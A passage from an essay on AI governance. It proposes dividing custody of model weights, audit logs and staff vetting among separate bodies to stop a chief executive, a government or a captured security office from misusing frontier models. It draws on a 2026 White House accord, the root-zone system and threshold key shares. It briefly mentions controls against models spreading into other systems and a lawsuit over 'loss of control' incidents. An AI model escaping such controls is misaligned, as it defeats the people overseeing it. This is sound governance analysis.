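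The auditors also need checking, and the paper suggests an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit that inspects accounting firms. Fees on listed companies and brokers fund the board, so no single company can threaten its income. But the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and has been able to remove them at will since a 2010 Supreme Court decision. It removed the chairman in 2021. A similar body for AI would be well protected from any one developer but much less so from the government.

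### The White House accord and existing laws

Voluntary promises and legal duties also leave the three powers inside the company. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It fits on one page. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

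1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, and prevent them from getting into other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

This arrangement resembles the banks' three lines of defence with a board committee above them. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a method of testing, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. Its first layer mainly concerns what models might do, so a chief executive who used a compliant model for his own ends could still satisfy much of it.

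The federal government may yet ask for more. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that a task force Trump announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the deadline is the start of February 2027.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the accord by specifying when a signatory needs an independent assessment. The company still chooses the evaluator, and can do without one if its model is as safe as a comparable model or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The code also asks for background checks on people who could access unreleased weights, but the company still carries out those checks.

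California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. It assigns neither task to the state, but California can investigate afterwards. In November 2026, its attorney general sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit may force a company to produce any logs it still has.

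### Three bodies and one file

The internet's naming system worked for years with an operation divided among three separate bodies. The root zone is the file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .fr, and the machines that answer for it. Until October 2016 a routine change went like this:

1. The domain's operator sent a request to ICANN, which checked that the change was technically sound and that the right people had asked for it.
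2. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and authorised the change.
3. Verisign edited the file, signed it and distributed it to the root servers.

ICANN couldn't publish changes to the internet's root zone file, and NTIA couldn't edit it. Verisign could have published an unauthorised change, but the file is public, so the owner of a damaged domain would have noticed quickly. AI developers can't rely on that kind of public check, because they can't publish the weights they are trying to protect, but they can still require the body carrying out a change to get another body's authorisation.

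ICANN checked changes to the internet's root zone, NTIA (part of the US Commerce Department) authorised them and Verisign published them, which is a different division from one between custody, logs and vetting. The three bodies were not entirely independent, because NTIA had agreements with both of the others. In 2005, a Commerce Department official asked ICANN to delay its decision on a .xxx domain for pornography, citing thousands of complaints. ICANN rejected the domain in 2007 and approved it only in 2011. ICANN knew that the department could refuse an authorisation, though the department never had to. People still disagree about how much the official's letter mattered.

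Control in practice can differ widely from control on paper. In January 1998, before ICANN existed, the computer scientist Jon Postel asked the operators of eight root servers to take the root zone from his machine instead of from the official source, run by a company that Verisign later bought. They complied because they trusted him. After American officials objected, he called it a test and reversed it. The custodians of a developer's model weights might likewise comply with a request from a respected chief scientist who had no formal power over the weights.

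Other governments disliked having one country authorise changes to a global system, and the United States gave up the role on 1 October 2016. The two remaining bodies are ICANN and Verisign, which ICANN pays to publish the file, so the arrangement is now weaker by the common-superior test. The system has kept working, probably because anyone can still inspect the published file.

### Three ways to allocate the powers

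The three allocations below are illustrations, and each places the powers differently.

Three units within the company could separately control the model weights, the audit logs and personnel vetting. Each unit would have its own head, and all three heads would report to the chief executive.

The company and outsiders can split the powers. The company keeps custody of the weights. The log keeper works for a committee of three outside directors, and an auditor holds a signed copy of every log root. Company investigators can bring a case against an employee, but an outside panel decides it. The panel must also agree before anyone dismisses or reassigns a custodian.

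In a shared-key arrangement, the company, a trustee and a state each hold one share of the key that decrypts the stored weights, and any two shares are enough. The trustee keeps the audit logs, and each holder vets its own staff.

| Allocation | Abusive chief executive | Abusive government | Captured security office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything under the chief executive | He can order all three heads to help | It must win over or coerce one person | The other two units can report the captured one |
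| Split between company and outsiders | He may get a copy but will struggle to hide it | It can coerce the company, but outsiders keep a record | The log exposes it, and the panel can remove the culprits |
| Shared key | He needs the trustee or the state, unless the weights are already decrypted | It has one share and needs one more | The company's share is useless alone, unless the weights are already decrypted |

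Kastner's August episode would succeed under the first allocation, because all three heads answer to the chief executive. The allocation works better when only one office is captured. If a foreign intelligence service recruited the head of custody, the log keeper would still have accurate records and could take them to an honest chief executive. This is probably why the first allocation is the easiest of the three for a company to accept.

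Under the split allocation, he could still order two custodians to copy the weights, but they could refuse without fearing for their clearances or jobs. If they obeyed, the log keeper would have a record that he couldn't delete without the help of at least two of the three directors. Even then, the auditor would notice that the log's new root didn't match the old one. To copy the weights and hide it, he would therefore need two custodians, two directors and a careless or corrupt auditor. But if he controls the full board, he can first replace the committee with friendlier directors, which leaves only the auditor to object.

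The shared key lets the trustee block access more firmly, but only to weights in storage, so it works best for models that a company keeps but rarely runs. One example is a version that never refuses a request, like the one Kastner's chief executive used. Few people need such a version often, so a company could store it encrypted and ask the trustee for the second share of the key each time someone needed to use it.

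Captured offices are a different problem under the shared key, because a thief can choose which holders to attack. The trustee might have only 20 employees and no experience of catching spies. It also keeps the logs in this example, so a corrupt trustee and a corrupt company office could together decrypt the weights and erase the record. Giving the logs to a fourth body would fix that, but that body would also need funding and vetting.

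No allocation is best in every column, but the split allocation has the fewest ways to fail completely, and a company could begin it without new law. A board could move the log keeper under a committee within a month. The outside panel would take longer, because somebody has to appoint its members and the company has to give up by contract some of its power to dismiss people. Adding a shared key for rarely used models would cost relatively little.

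### How much power should a government have?

People who want to restrain AI executives disagree about how far to trust the government, a question that matters for both the outside panel and the state's key share.

Those who favour a large role for government can point out that it is one of the few bodies a rich company can't buy, dismiss or outlast. It can punish false statements and search intelligence files, and voters can replace its leaders, unlike a company's. A private trustee might give in to a chief executive who controlled the world's most capable model, whereas a state has police and courts. A government without custody can still pass laws, issue orders and seize property. Written rules might restrain it better than private pressure does.

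Opponents reply that giving government a formal role would make pressure easier to apply and harder to see. Trump's revocation of his political opponents' security clearances shows how a government can use vetting against people it dislikes, and a vetting authority under its control could remove custodians who refused an improper order. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic sued. The government had no role in the custody of Anthropic's models at the time. If the company had needed an official's approval to deploy each new model, the official could have quietly withheld it until the company dropped the limits, and there might have been no public label to challenge.

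Both arguments are sound, so it helps to ask which parts of each power a government needs. In vetting, it needs to supply information but doesn't need to make the decision. An agency could tell the outside panel that a candidate has undisclosed contact with a foreign service, and the panel could weigh that against the rest of the file. However, panel members might need security clearances to read the evidence. If so, the government would choose who could sit on the panel and could remove a member in the middle of a case. A statute could let members finish the cases they have started unless a judge agrees to remove them.

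With key shares, the rule for combining them determines how much leverage the state has.

| Rule | Who can decrypt | Who can block alone | Whose help an abusive government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share each, any two decrypt | Any two holders | Nobody | The company's or the trustee's |
| One share each, all three decrypt | All three together | Each holder | The company's and the trustee's |
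| Company has two shares, the others have one each, any three decrypt | The company with either of the others | The company | The company's |

Requiring all three makes a secret seizure hardest, but lets the state stop the company from using its own model. Under the two-of-three rule, the state can't block anything alone, but it could decrypt a stored copy with the trustee's help over the company's objection. The third rule avoids both problems. The company can go to the trustee if the state refuses, and the state and trustee can't decrypt a copy without the company because they hold only two shares between them. The chief executive still can't act alone. The rule fails if the government can coerce the company, as governments often can within their own borders.

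A consortium could reduce that last risk for the state's share, though not for the company's. Suppose three governments split the state's share so that any two can use it, and each has an independent 10% chance of becoming abusive over some period. One government holding the share alone would be abusive with probability 10%. At least two of the three would be abusive with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

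The arrangement also makes a timely response more likely. If each of the three governments independently answers a request in time 90% of the time, at least two will do so 97.2% of the time, leaving a 2.8% risk that too few respond. The true risk is likely to be higher because allied governments share intelligence, suppliers and sometimes politics. They would also have to agree on who runs the hardware that combines their pieces and which country hosts it.
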